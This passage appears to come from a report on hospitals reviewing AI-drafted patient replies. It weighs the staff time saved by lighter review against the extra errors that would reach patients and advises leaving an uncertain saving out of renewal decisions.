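Lighter review saves staff time but may let more errors reach patients. In the earlier example of 10,000 AI-drafted replies with a 2% error rate, spending 30 seconds less on each review would save 83 hours, worth $12,500. If reviewers then caught 20% of errors instead of 60%, another 80 errors would reach patients. The hospital would save about $156 per additional error, and one avoidable hospital admission could cost more than the entire $12,500. Managers who don't know how the catch rate changed should leave that saving out of the renewal decision.
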